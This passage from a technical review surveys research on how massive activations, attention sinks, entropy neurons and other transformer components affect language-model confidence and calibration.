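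All five models have the same perplexity, yet their largest activations range from 186 to 38,470. The model in the last row has far larger spikes and fewer sinks, the reverse of the DynamicTanh result. The sink result needs some caution because the researchers measured sinks on 64-token texts, which are shorter than any context this model had to predict from in training.

Sinks also depended on the width of the attention heads. With 8 channels per head instead of 128, only 4.1% of heads had a sink, and perplexity rose to 11.3. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that a head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from the other keys.

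The gating results support An and colleagues' view that sinks let a head reduce its output, since only a gate that responded to the input replaced them. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters, in which gating cut the attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. A gate shared by all heads also reduced the activations but left 30.1% of attention on the first token. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin did not reproduce the benefit of gating in their own models, which had only about one million parameters.

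Sandwich normalisation and DynamicTanh can remove a model's spikes, but they keep its attention sinks. The sinks' changing share of attention is a more plausible influence on confidence than the spikes are, so a model without spikes could still become overconfident in the same way. In a gated model, the gate value at the answer's token plays the equivalent role, and an experimenter could change it directly.

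### Softmax-1 and OrthoAdam

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) argued that attention sinks and outlier channels have different causes. They trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters and found large values in the same channels at every token. The values were most extreme at the first token, but a sink there cannot easily explain the large values at all the others.

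They traced sinks to the requirement that attention weights sum to one. Their replacement for softmax, softmax-1, adds one to the denominator:

$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

If a head attends to only two tokens and gives each a score of −3, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.5, while softmax-1 gives each 0.045, so the head adds very little. Softmax-1 has the same effect as adding an empty token with a score of zero, which takes the rest of the attention.

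Softmax-1 reduced the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%, and Kaul and colleagues report no loss of performance. In another test, they let the first ten tokens all attend to one another. An attention sink still formed, but at the fifth token, which suggests that the first token usually becomes the sink because every later token can attend to it.

The outlier channels remained. Kaul and colleagues measured them with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is about 3 for values from a normal distribution and nearly 1,000 for a vector of 1,000 channels with a single non-zero value.

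Kurtosis depended strongly on the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training. It was 140 with Adam, the usual choice for transformers, 70 with RMSProp, a related method, and about 3 with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Adam and RMSProp scale each weight's updates using running averages for that weight, which can cause unusually large changes in the weights of one channel. But the SGD model also learned most slowly and had the highest perplexity, so its low kurtosis might be partly due to poorer training.

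OrthoAdam helps separate these explanations. It keeps Adam's running averages but first rotates the gradients (the directions in which training changes the weights), so that an average no longer corresponds to a single weight. Together, softmax-1 and OrthoAdam reduced the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3% and kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1. The researchers report that OrthoAdam removed the outliers without reducing performance. This is good evidence that outlier channels come from how a model learns and are not necessary for prediction.

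Outliers persisted after softmax-1, whereas in the gating experiments spikes shrank along with the sinks. The results may differ because the teams measured different things. Sun and colleagues recorded the single largest value, which is usually at a sink, while Kaul and colleagues also looked at channels that are large at every token. Removing sinks could eliminate the first kind of extreme value and leave the second.

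OrthoAdam is the more relevant method for confidence because outlier channels are present at the answer's token. But a hidden state with low kurtosis can still have a dominant component. The vectors (10, 0, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5, 5) have the same length and root mean square, but only the first has an outlier. If training only spreads a large component over many channels, the divisor in the final normalisation stays the same, and the model's confidence could too. Neither kurtosis nor perplexity can show whether this happened.

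### Spikes in ungated MLPs

The spikes in Llama models typically come from gated MLP blocks. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) found spikes in GPT-nano, a 124-million-parameter model with ungated MLP blocks. These spikes were in the MLP activations, not the hidden state. The inputs to the MLP blocks stayed moderate, ranging from about −7 to 7 on average, and the large values appeared only after the first weight matrix and the non-linear function.

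The researchers suggest that some tokens line up closely with particular rows of that matrix, which gives a few neurons very large inputs. They did not explain why this happens at certain tokens and layers. Across the 22 runs they compared, spikes were smaller when normalisation subtracted the mean or a chosen percentile, but they did not disappear.

Sun and colleagues trained an ungated model whose largest activation was 3,369, close to the gated baseline's. Even their model with only attention blocks reached 637. Shvetsov and colleagues describe their finding as a challenge to the view that spikes are specific to gated MLPs, but the results from Sun and colleagues were already evidence against it. Gating makes it easier to produce a huge value in one step, but other designs can build one up over several layers.

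The non-linear function had a stronger effect on the size of the spikes. Squaring the output of ReLU made them much larger. Shvetsov and colleagues also trained versions that capped the squared values. The spike sizes below are for the second layer.

| Function in the MLP | Largest spike | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 42 | 3.290 |
| GELU | 43 | 3.260 |
| Squared ReLU, run 1 | 1,055 | 3.251 |
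| Squared ReLU, run 2 | 249 | 3.233 |
| Squared ReLU, run 3 | 178 | 3.236 |
| Squared ReLU, capped at 50 | 50 | 3.236 |
| Squared ReLU, capped at 15 | 15 | 3.242 |

The run with the largest spikes had the highest loss of the three, but three runs are too few to show that the spikes caused it. With a cap of 50, the loss was 3.236 in each of three runs. The tighter cap was slightly worse, perhaps because it also removed useful information.

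The network learned with this cap in place and could adjust its other weights to compensate, whereas the clipping in INSIDE changed a finished model while it was answering. A harmless cap during training is therefore weak evidence that clipping a finished model would be harmless, or that it would change confidence in the same way. The loss figures also do not separate confidence on right answers from confidence on wrong ones.

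### Replacing spikes with bias vectors

In *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed massive activations from trained models without destroying the sinks those activations support. Their aim was quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values. If these are spread evenly from −2,000 to 2,000, they are about 267 apart, which erases most differences between ordinary activations.

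The method relies on the fact that a token with a spike varies very little after normalisation. In LLaMA-2-7B, the variance of its channels across texts was about 0.0001, compared with about 1 for ordinary tokens. Chen and colleagues (not the team behind INSIDE) call this nearly fixed vector a bias vector. The key matrix turns it into a key that points away from the keys of ordinary tokens, with a cosine similarity of about −0.55, while the queries of ordinary tokens point towards it, with a similarity of about 0.50. The value matrix shrinks it almost to zero, which fits the small value vectors that An and colleagues found at sinks.

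Since the keys and values hardly change, the model does not have to compute them each time. The researchers ran 64 short texts through the model and stored the average key and value at each layer for the tokens with spikes. At inference, the method sets these tokens' MLP activations to zero before the output matrix that would create the spike. In later layers, it inserts the stored keys and values so that other tokens can still use the sink. Near the end of the network, it restores an average hidden state, because the last layers would otherwise act to cancel a spike that no longer exists.

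The table compares the original models with the altered ones. Accuracy is the average over eight common-sense reasoning tests. The 16-bit columns isolate the effect of replacing the spikes, and the last column adds 4-bit quantisation.

| Model | Perplexity, 16-bit | Accuracy, 16-bit | Accuracy with replacement, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.81 → 7.82 | 60.99% → 60.91% | 57.19% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.47 → 5.48 | 62.44% → 62.44% | 60.26% |
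| LLaMA-2-70B | 3.32 → 3.33 | 68.95% → 68.84% | 65.22% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 5.32 → 5.35 | 66.89% → 65.84% | 62.75% |

For comparison, ordinary rounding to 4 bits reduced the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B to 35.56%. At 16 bits, replacing the spikes changed accuracy little except in Mistral, which lost about one percentage point. This method goes further than replacing a massive activation with its average, because the huge value never enters the hidden state. The results show that the trained models depend on the keys and values that spikes produce and very little on the spikes themselves.

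Chen and colleagues assess the language models by accuracy and perplexity. Neither measure would show whether the altered model assigns the same confidence to its wrong answers as the original does.

### Equal loss and different confidence

Language-modelling loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss. Both rise if a model becomes more certain of its wrong answers and nothing else changes, but greater confidence in right answers can offset the increase.

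Take two invented models that answer 100 questions with two options each. Both get the same 80 right.

| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

Models A and B have the same accuracy and loss, but model A is calibrated, while model B's average confidence is 14 percentage points above its accuracy. Model B also separates right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 1.0 compared with model A's 0.5. Two designs with equal loss could differ in calibration or in AUROC.

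Perplexity on ordinary text is an even less sensitive test, because answers to factual questions make up a small part of the text. Sun and colleagues report perplexity to one decimal place, so two models reported at 10.1 could differ in loss by about 0.01. If 1% of the tokens were factual answers, the loss on those tokens could rise by up to 1 without changing the reported figure, which would cut the typical probability of the correct token to 37% of its previous value.

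Sun and colleagues report no ECE, output entropy or confidence on wrong answers for any of their models. Their results show that a model can predict text well without very large activations, but not whether it would be less overconfident. Testing this would require giving pre-norm and sandwich models the same questions and comparing their accuracy and their confidence on wrong answers. Each design would need several training runs, because separately trained models also differ in which questions they answer correctly.

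Chen and colleagues' method would allow a more controlled test, because the original and altered models have the same weights. An experimenter could run both at 16 bits, without quantisation, and compare their confidence on each question. Any difference would come from removing the spikes or from fixing the keys and values at their averages. The test would not show how the sinks themselves affect confidence, because the inserted keys and values keep them in place.

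## Final-layer neurons that adjust confidence through normalisation

The experiments on massive activations measured accuracy and perplexity but not confidence. A small group of neurons in the last MLP block is more clearly linked to confidence. Changing their activations changes token confidence, usually without changing the predicted token. Several of them make the model less confident when active.

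Wes Gurnee and colleagues found these neurons in GPT-2 and named them entropy neurons because they alter the entropy, or spread, of the next-token probabilities. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work.

### Directions that barely affect the logits

The unembedding matrix turns the normalised hidden state into logits (768 channels into 50,257 logits in GPT-2 Small). Each neuron in the last MLP block multiplies its activation by a vector of output weights, $w_{\text{out}}$.

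Entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small have unusually large output weights, yet these weights seem to do almost nothing to the prediction. The measure of this is

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w_{\text{out}}) = \mathrm{Var}_{t}\left(\frac{w_U^{(t)} \cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\lVert w_U^{(t)}\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert}\right),$$

where $w_U^{(t)}$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$, and the variance is over the whole vocabulary. A low value means that the neuron pushes all logits by nearly the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. But training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which would have shrunk these weights if they were useless. Stolfo and colleagues inferred that the neurons affect the output in some other way.

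Researchers found an effective null space in GPT-2 Small by applying singular value decomposition to its unembedding matrix. This gives perpendicular directions in the hidden state, each with a singular value that measures how strongly it affects the logits. The singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th of 768 directions. The last dozen directions therefore form the null space, where even a large vector hardly changes any logit directly.

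The share of a neuron's output weights that lies in this space is

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_0^\top w_{\text{out}} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert},$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the null-space directions. With 12 of 768 directions, a randomly oriented vector would have a $\rho$ of about 0.13. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into the null space, so their $\rho$ is close to 1.

The final normalisation explains why this matters. Suppose the hidden state has length $r$ after LayerNorm subtracts its mean, and a neuron adds a vector of length $a$ in the null space, at right angles to it. The length becomes $\sqrt{r^2+a^2}$, so LayerNorm divides everything by a larger number. Apart from the learned shift, every logit shrinks by the same factor, which is equivalent to dividing the logits by a temperature of

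$$T = \sqrt{1 + a^2/r^2}.$$

If $a = r$, the temperature is 1.41. With two candidate tokens, a probability of 0.90 falls to 0.83. The spike in channel 4 of the four-channel example lowered confidence in the same way.

This temperature changes from token to token with the neuron's activation, unlike the fixed temperature used for calibration. A neuron can also make the model more confident. If the hidden state already has a component in the null space, the neuron can cancel part of it, which shrinks the divisor.

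The length $a$ is the activation multiplied by the length of the output weights, so the activation doesn't have to be enormous. One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer, has an average activation of about 9 on repeated text. This is much smaller in magnitude than the −499 that Raman and colleagues found in an early MLP block of LLaMA-3.2-3B.

### The frozen-normalisation test

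To check this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced one neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss in two ways. Let $h$ be the original final hidden state, $h'$ the altered one, $\sigma(h)$ the divisor that LayerNorm computes from $h$, and $L(h, s)$ the loss when LayerNorm divides by $s$. The total and direct effects are

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|L(h,\sigma(h)) - L(h',\sigma(h'))\bigr|, \qquad \mathrm{DE} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|L(h,\sigma(h)) - L(h',\sigma(h))\bigr|.$$

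The direct effect (DE) is a neuron's effect when the divisor is frozen at its original value. If a neuron acts mainly through normalisation, freezing the divisor should remove most of its effect, so $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ gives the share of the total effect (TE) due to normalisation. In the four-channel example, deleting the spike in channel 4 while keeping the old divisor would leave A's probability at 0.55, so this share would be 100%.

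The researchers ran the test on 25,600 tokens of web text from the C4 collection, comparing six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 random neurons. The total and direct effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons, but they differed substantially for the entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was a small fraction of the total.

LLaMA2 7B has similar neurons, although it uses RMSNorm. Stolfo and colleagues set each last-layer neuron to its average over 4,000 tokens. For one group of neurons, this changed the entropy of the output but rarely changed the most likely token. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), compared with about 30% to 40% in two Pythia models and Gemma 2B.

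The reason for this variation is unclear, but dropout may be a factor. Dropout randomly sets activations to zero during training, which favours models that store information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training used dropout on the hidden state. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially in the last ten or so directions, which gives entropy neurons a more distinct null space to use.

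The test uses absolute changes in loss, so it shows the route a neuron acts through but not whether it makes the model more or less confident. The researchers looked at individual predictions to determine that.

### A cap that makes the model more confident

Stolfo and colleagues capped neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small at its average activation. This made the model more confident, the opposite of the effect ReAct has when it similarly caps the features of an image classifier. The model's loss fell slightly on tokens it had predicted correctly and rose on confident mistakes. In one passage, the model wrongly predicted that "Mes" would continue as "otherapy", and the neuron's high activation limited the loss.

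In the two-token example, lowering the confidence from 0.90 to 0.83 adds 0.09 to the loss if the prediction is right and subtracts 0.56 if it is wrong. This lowers the average loss if more than about 13% of such predictions are wrong. A calibrated model would be wrong only 10% of the time at 0.90 confidence, so the adjustment helps only if the model would otherwise be overconfident.

Applying the same cap to the strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B also lowered entropy, which reduced loss on correct predictions and increased it on incorrect ones. In both models, a large activation at the predicting token had been lowering the model's confidence.

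The effect was strongest on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages from C4, so that GPT-2 Small could predict the second copy from the first. Loss and entropy fell sharply in the second copy, and four of the six entropy neurons changed their average activation substantially. When the researchers limited neuron 2378 to its average from the first copy, entropy in the second copy fell by up to a further 70%. Doing the same to two of the other neurons slightly raised entropy, so not every entropy neuron lowers confidence.

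Exact repetition of 100 tokens is unusual, so the researchers also tested 1,000 natural passages that contained a repeated six-token phrase. Capping neuron 2378 still reduced entropy, by up to 20%. Another neuron, number 2870, raised entropy mainly at the start of a repetition. If a text mentions "Mr. Smith" and "Mr." appears again later, "Smith" is a reasonable guess for the next word, but the text may be about to introduce someone else.

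Attention heads earlier in the network help activate these neurons. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which lets the model copy a sequence. Stolfo and colleagues forced the strongest induction head to attend only to the first token, as heads often do when they have nothing to copy. Neuron 2378's average activation on repeated text fell from about 9 to about 4. Forcing two more induction heads to do the same brought the activation close to its level on the first copy of the text, but doing this to other heads had little effect.

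They then replaced the strongest head's output with its average over repeated text, which kept the general signal of repetition but removed information about the specific tokens. The neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, so it seems to respond mostly to repetition itself rather than to particular tokens. This is also a concrete way for attention to the first token to affect confidence, although the researchers measured the neuron's activation here, not the resulting change in entropy.

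These experiments tested next-token prediction in ordinary text. Stolfo and colleagues used entropy and loss as proxies for confidence and suggested studying question answering in future work. Capping neuron 2378 showed that a large activation can lower a model's confidence, but the experiment did not measure how often this prevents an overconfident answer to a factual question.

### Token frequency neurons

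Other neurons in the last layer change the logits directly. A model with no information about the next token can still do better than chance by giving common tokens such as "the" a higher probability. In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found that the output probabilities tend to move closer to the overall token frequencies as the model becomes less certain. The Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, is public, so they could calculate those frequencies exactly.

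If $p_{\text{freq},t}$ is the frequency of token $t$, the token frequency direction has one entry per token:

$$v_t = \log p_{\text{freq},t} - \mathrm{mean}(\log p_{\text{freq}}).$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the logits favours common tokens, while subtracting it favours rare ones. Token frequency neurons are those whose effect depends largely on this direction. To find them, the researchers again set each neuron to its average, but now restored the logits' original component along $v$. If $l$ are the original logits and $l'$ the logits after the change, the corrected ones are

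$$\tilde{l} = l' + \frac{l \cdot v - l' \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v.$$

The total effect is the change in loss with $l'$, and the direct effect is the change in loss with $\tilde{l}$. As in the frozen-normalisation test, a large gap between them shows how the neuron acts.

The clearest case was neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M. When it was more active, the model's output moved towards the token frequencies and its confidence fell, which increased the loss on correct predictions. The neuron did this by suppressing common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur, so suppressing them brings its output closer to the token frequencies.

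For example, suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a neuron subtracts half of $v$ from the logits.

| Model's prediction | Probabilities of A, B, C before | Probabilities of A, B, C after |
|---|---|---|
| The common token A | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.71, 0.19, 0.11 |
| The rare token C | 0.15, 0.05, 0.80 | 0.07, 0.03, 0.90 |

The same change lowers confidence in the common token and raises it in the rare one. This may explain a puzzling result on repeated text, where neuron 417's activation rose but returning it to its average made the model less certain. Repetition lets a model predict even rare words with confidence, and suppressing common tokens would then increase that confidence. Stolfo and colleagues do not test this explanation.

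They also found token frequency neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons had a much larger effect on the distance between the output and the token frequencies, so the relative importance of the two mechanisms also varies between models.

### GPT-2 without normalisation

If entropy neurons work by changing the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by, they should stop working in a model where that divisor is constant. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models from four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number in one LayerNorm step at a time, and continued training so that the network could adapt.

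Setting each of three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium to its average increased the loss of the original model but had no effect on the model without normalisation. This result supports the mechanism Stolfo and colleagues had proposed using a different method. Removing normalisation may not explain all of the difference, however, because further training with LayerNorm still in place also weakened the neurons.

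The model without normalisation was also more overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. Its expected calibration error was 0.034, compared with probably 0.019 for the original (the paper prints 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020). All four models showed the same tendency. Baroni and colleagues think the increase in overconfidence is too large to be explained by the loss of entropy neurons alone, and suggest that other blocks may also work less well when the size of their inputs varies more.

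GPT-2 Medium also lost its extreme first-token values when LayerNorm was removed. In the models with LayerNorm, the length of the first token's hidden state grew from about 500 to 3,600, while in the model without it the length stayed between about 300 and 500. The share of attention heads with a sink at the first token fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. The original model had much larger spikes but better calibration. This counts against the idea that shrinking such spikes is enough to reduce overconfidence, although the experiment changed too much at once to isolate their effect.

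The largest version, GPT-2 XL, also shows how large errors can become when the normalised values have no limit. Its median loss on The Pile was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, but three texts out of 10,000 raised its mean loss to 130. These texts contained control characters, such as tabs, that were missing from the additional training text. The loss on some tokens reached about 5 million, which means the model was almost infinitely certain that the correct next token would not appear. RMSNorm and LayerNorm prevent errors this extreme because their output is bounded.

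### Entropy neurons in newer models

Stolfo and colleagues tested models released up to early 2024. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) used LogitVar and $\rho$ to look for entropy neurons in GPT-2, Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and found candidates in all five. In Llama-3-8B, however, the candidates had smaller output weights than other neurons, so large weights are not a reliable way to find them.

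Their experiment measured which answers the models gave, rather than how confident the models were. They gave each model a false statement and asked it to complete the same sentence, for example "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". A model can copy "Japanese" from the prompt, answer "English" from memory, or say something else. The researchers set the entropy neurons to their average values and compared the result with doing the same to 100 random sets of as many neurons.

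The intervention changed the source of only 0.1% to 1.0% of answers. This effect was larger than that of at least 98% of random sets of neurons in GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, and about 91% in the other two models. Most of the clear changes were towards copying. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of the answers that had come from neither source switched to the false statement, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. This fits the finding that some entropy neurons lower a model's confidence when text repeats.

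But these answer changes cannot come from normalisation alone in Llama-3-8B. The researchers always took the most likely token, and RMSNorm without a learned shift rescales all logits equally, which leaves their order unchanged. The neurons must also have some direct effect on the logits. When Tighidet and colleagues instead set them to three standard deviations above their average, or to the highest value observed if that was lower, 99.5% of Llama-3-8B's answers changed source. This may be because an extreme activation shrinks the rest of the hidden state so much that the neurons' small direct effects decide the answer. In Phi-1.5, the same intervention changed only 1.0% of answers.

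Entropy neurons also do not seem to explain why models become more or less confident after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after this stage, selecting ten neurons from each with large output weights and low LogitVar. The two sets largely overlapped, and the shared neurons had very similar weights. The paper compared only the neurons' weights, so the same neurons could still be active on different tokens after post-training.

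### Calibration across layers

Confidence may also change before the last MLP block. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) tracked accuracy and calibration across the layers of four models on MMLU. They applied the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the hidden state at the answer position after each layer, as if that layer were the last. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a probability for each answer option after each layer.

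Each of the four models has 32 layers, numbered here from 0 to 31.

| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy levels off | ECE rises | ECE falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 22 | 25–26 | 26–28 | 29–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Mistral-7B | 16–17 | 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24 | 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |

In Llama-3-8B, accuracy was nearly constant from layer 17, but calibration worsened after layer 25 and recovered only in the last few layers. Phi-2 and Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern in later layers. In Llama-2-7B, expected calibration error (ECE) rose while accuracy was still improving, so the two changes are harder to separate. The paper plots ECE without listing the values. For Phi-2, it also plots confidence against accuracy, which confirms that the calibration error before the recovery is overconfidence.

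Joshi and colleagues call the last stage a "confidence correction phase". It was clearest on MMLU. On tests of grammar, sentiment and cause and effect, accuracy usually improved more gradually or stayed poor, which made a separate correction hard to identify. The logit lens also reads an answer from the hidden state at layer 28, but the model passes that state to layer 29 and never answers from it directly. The high ECE at that depth suggests that stopping the computation there would give poorly calibrated answers, but it does not establish that the model first becomes overconfident and then corrects itself.

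The researchers tested the role of the null space by deleting the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of the unembedding matrix's singular values. Accuracy hardly changed, and calibration moved slightly in both directions. The deletion comes after normalisation, so entropy neurons can still enlarge the divisor, and the result isn't evidence against them. Removing their tiny direct effect on the logits also makes the null space more complete. The frozen-normalisation test is better because it blocks the route the neurons use.

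Joshi and colleagues also looked for a direction in the hidden state that improves calibration. For Phi-2, they took the change made by each of the last three layers, scaled it to length one, and averaged the results:

$$\hat{c} = \tfrac{1}{3}(c_{29}+c_{30}+c_{31}), \qquad c_i = \frac{A_i - A_{i-1}}{\lVert A_i - A_{i-1}\rVert},$$

where $A_i$ is the hidden state after layer $i$. (An appendix instead describes finding the direction with linear probes.) Adding a positive multiple of $\hat{c}$ to the hidden state lowered ECE without reducing accuracy. A direction calculated from humanities questions also worked for other MMLU subjects and for TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

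The direction was not concentrated in the null space, so Joshi and colleagues regard it as a separate mechanism. But adding any vector can lengthen the hidden state and so flatten the probabilities, which could explain the lower ECE. The paper does not compare $\hat{c}$ with random directions of the same length. Searches for a similar direction in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B did not find one that consistently improved calibration. The fall in ECE over the last layers appears in several models, but its cause remains unknown.

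### Clipping near the output

A method that clips every large activation near the output would also limit entropy neurons when they are most active, which could make the model more confident in its mistakes. If clipping shrinks the normalisation divisor and all the logits grow together, the model still chooses the same answers but gives them higher probabilities. The method could therefore pass an accuracy test even if it removed much of what limits the model's confidence.

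The risk depends on where the clipping takes place. INSIDE clips the hidden state at the penultimate layer, before the last MLP block runs, so entropy neurons in that block can still respond. Clipping after the last layer would act on their output directly, but limits set separately for each channel could still miss most of it. Null-space directions do not necessarily line up with individual channels, so a neuron's contribution might be spread thinly over hundreds of them.

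An experiment could measure the risk by clipping the hidden state after the last layer under two conditions, one with the divisor recalculated and one with it frozen at its original value, and comparing confidence on right and wrong answers. If confidence in wrong answers rose only when the divisor was recalculated, the clipping would be removing a limit on confidence that works through normalisation. The neuron interventions above did not measure calibration on factual questions, and the newest model they used was Llama-3-8B, from 2024.

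## Attention heads and MLP blocks that inflate stated confidence

Entropy neurons act on the probability of the next token, but the confidence users usually see is a number or phrase the model writes when asked. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that push this stated confidence too high. (They are not the Zhao and colleagues who studied feature shaping in image classifiers.) They tested instruction-tuned versions of two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, and Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28. The questions came from MMLU; PopQA, a set of 14,267 short factual questions; and NQOpen, a set of 3,610 questions based on Google searches.

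### Swapping the model's wrong answer for the right one

In each test, the model answers a question, and a second message asks it to rate its confidence in that answer from 0 to 99. For every question the model got wrong, Zhao and colleagues prepared two versions of the conversation. One keeps the model's answer, and the other replaces it with the correct answer, as if the model had given it. Every other token is the same, so any difference in the rating must come from the answer.

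A rating has no single token to track, so the researchers compare a set of high numbers, $H$ = {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99}, with a set of low ones, $L$ = {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}. Their target-set logit difference is

$$\mathrm{TSLD} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c\in H} z_c - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c\in L} z_c,$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of the first token of the number $c$, just before the model writes its rating. If the high numbers have an average logit of 12 and the low ones 2, TSLD is 10. Changes in TSLD had a correlation of 0.815 with changes in stated confidence in Qwen2.5-3B, and 0.734 in Llama-3.2-3B.

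The subtraction cancels any constant added to all the logits, but not a factor that multiplies them. If an entropy neuron halved every logit, TSLD would fall from 10 to 5, even though the same number would still have the highest logit.

Zhao and colleagues searched for components using only the errors where inserting the correct answer sharply lowered TSLD. They excluded errors where TSLD rose or hardly changed, because opposite effects would cancel in an average. When they repeated the search on errors where the correct answer raised TSLD, the ten highest-ranked components were all different from the original ten, so the main results describe only one kind of confident error.

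A control experiment on Qwen2.5-3B helps to explain why the correct answer makes a model less confident. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model answered "architect", and the researchers tried four kinds of substitute.

| Substitute | Example | Average change in TSLD | Top-ten components in common with the main search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
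| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

The correct answer, a plausible error and an absurd phrase all lowered confidence by about the same amount. The components seem to respond to whether the model itself produced the answer, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that they are largely insensitive to whether the answer is right. The search also left out questions the model had answered correctly, so it can't show that these components behave differently on errors.

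### Attribution patching with integrated gradients

To find the components, the researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge runs from component $a$ to a later component $b$ if the output of $a$ reaches the input of $b$ through the hidden state. Qwen2.5-3B has 527,743 such edges, too many to test one at a time by rerunning the model.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of each edge from gradients, which measure how much TSLD would change if an input changed slightly. The score is

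$$\mathrm{score}(a\to b) = \left(o_a^{\text{own}} - o_a^{\text{swap}}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\left.\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{TSLD}}{\partial\,\mathrm{input}_b}\right|_{x_k},$$

where $o_a^{\text{own}}$ is the output of $a$ when the conversation contains the model's own answer, and $o_a^{\text{swap}}$ is its output after the swap. The points $x_k$ lie on a straight line between the two sets of activations, and the researchers used $m = 5$ of them. Averaging over several points is the "integrated gradients" part of the method.

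A score based on a single gradient can miss an important component. Suppose TSLD rises one-for-one with a component's output $x$ until $x$ reaches 1, and then stays flat. If $x$ is 2 with the model's own answer and 0 after the swap, the true effect is 1. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so using that gradient alone would give a score of 0. The gradients at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 average 0.6, and multiplying by the change of 2 in $x$ gives a score of 1.2.

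Zhao and colleagues then tested how much the highest-scoring edges affect TSLD. Keeping only the top 2,000 to 3,000 edges preserved at least 70% of the TSLD difference between the two conversations. Removing the top 3,000 lowered TSLD by 74% to 79% on PopQA and NQOpen.

### The top ten components

A component's score is the sum of the scores of its edges. The table lists the components that were in the top ten for all three datasets, numbering layers and heads from zero. The last column comes from a separate test on PopQA and NQOpen that replaced one component's output at the last token with its output from the swapped conversation.

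| Model | In the top ten on every dataset | Largest effects when replaced alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | MLP blocks 24–28, 30 and 35; head 5 in layer 24 | MLP blocks 30, 35 and 26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MLP blocks 0, 14, 23, 25 and 27; head 3 in layer 14; head 18 in layer 13 | Head 3 in layer 14; MLP block 27; head 18 in layer 13 |

Any two datasets share at least eight of the ten components, which suggests that each model uses mostly the same ones whatever the subject. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, nine of the ten were the same for PopQA and NQOpen, all of them MLP blocks in layers 18 to 27. The wording of the request made more difference, since six to eight of the original ten remained when Qwen2.5-3B was asked for its confidence in three other ways.

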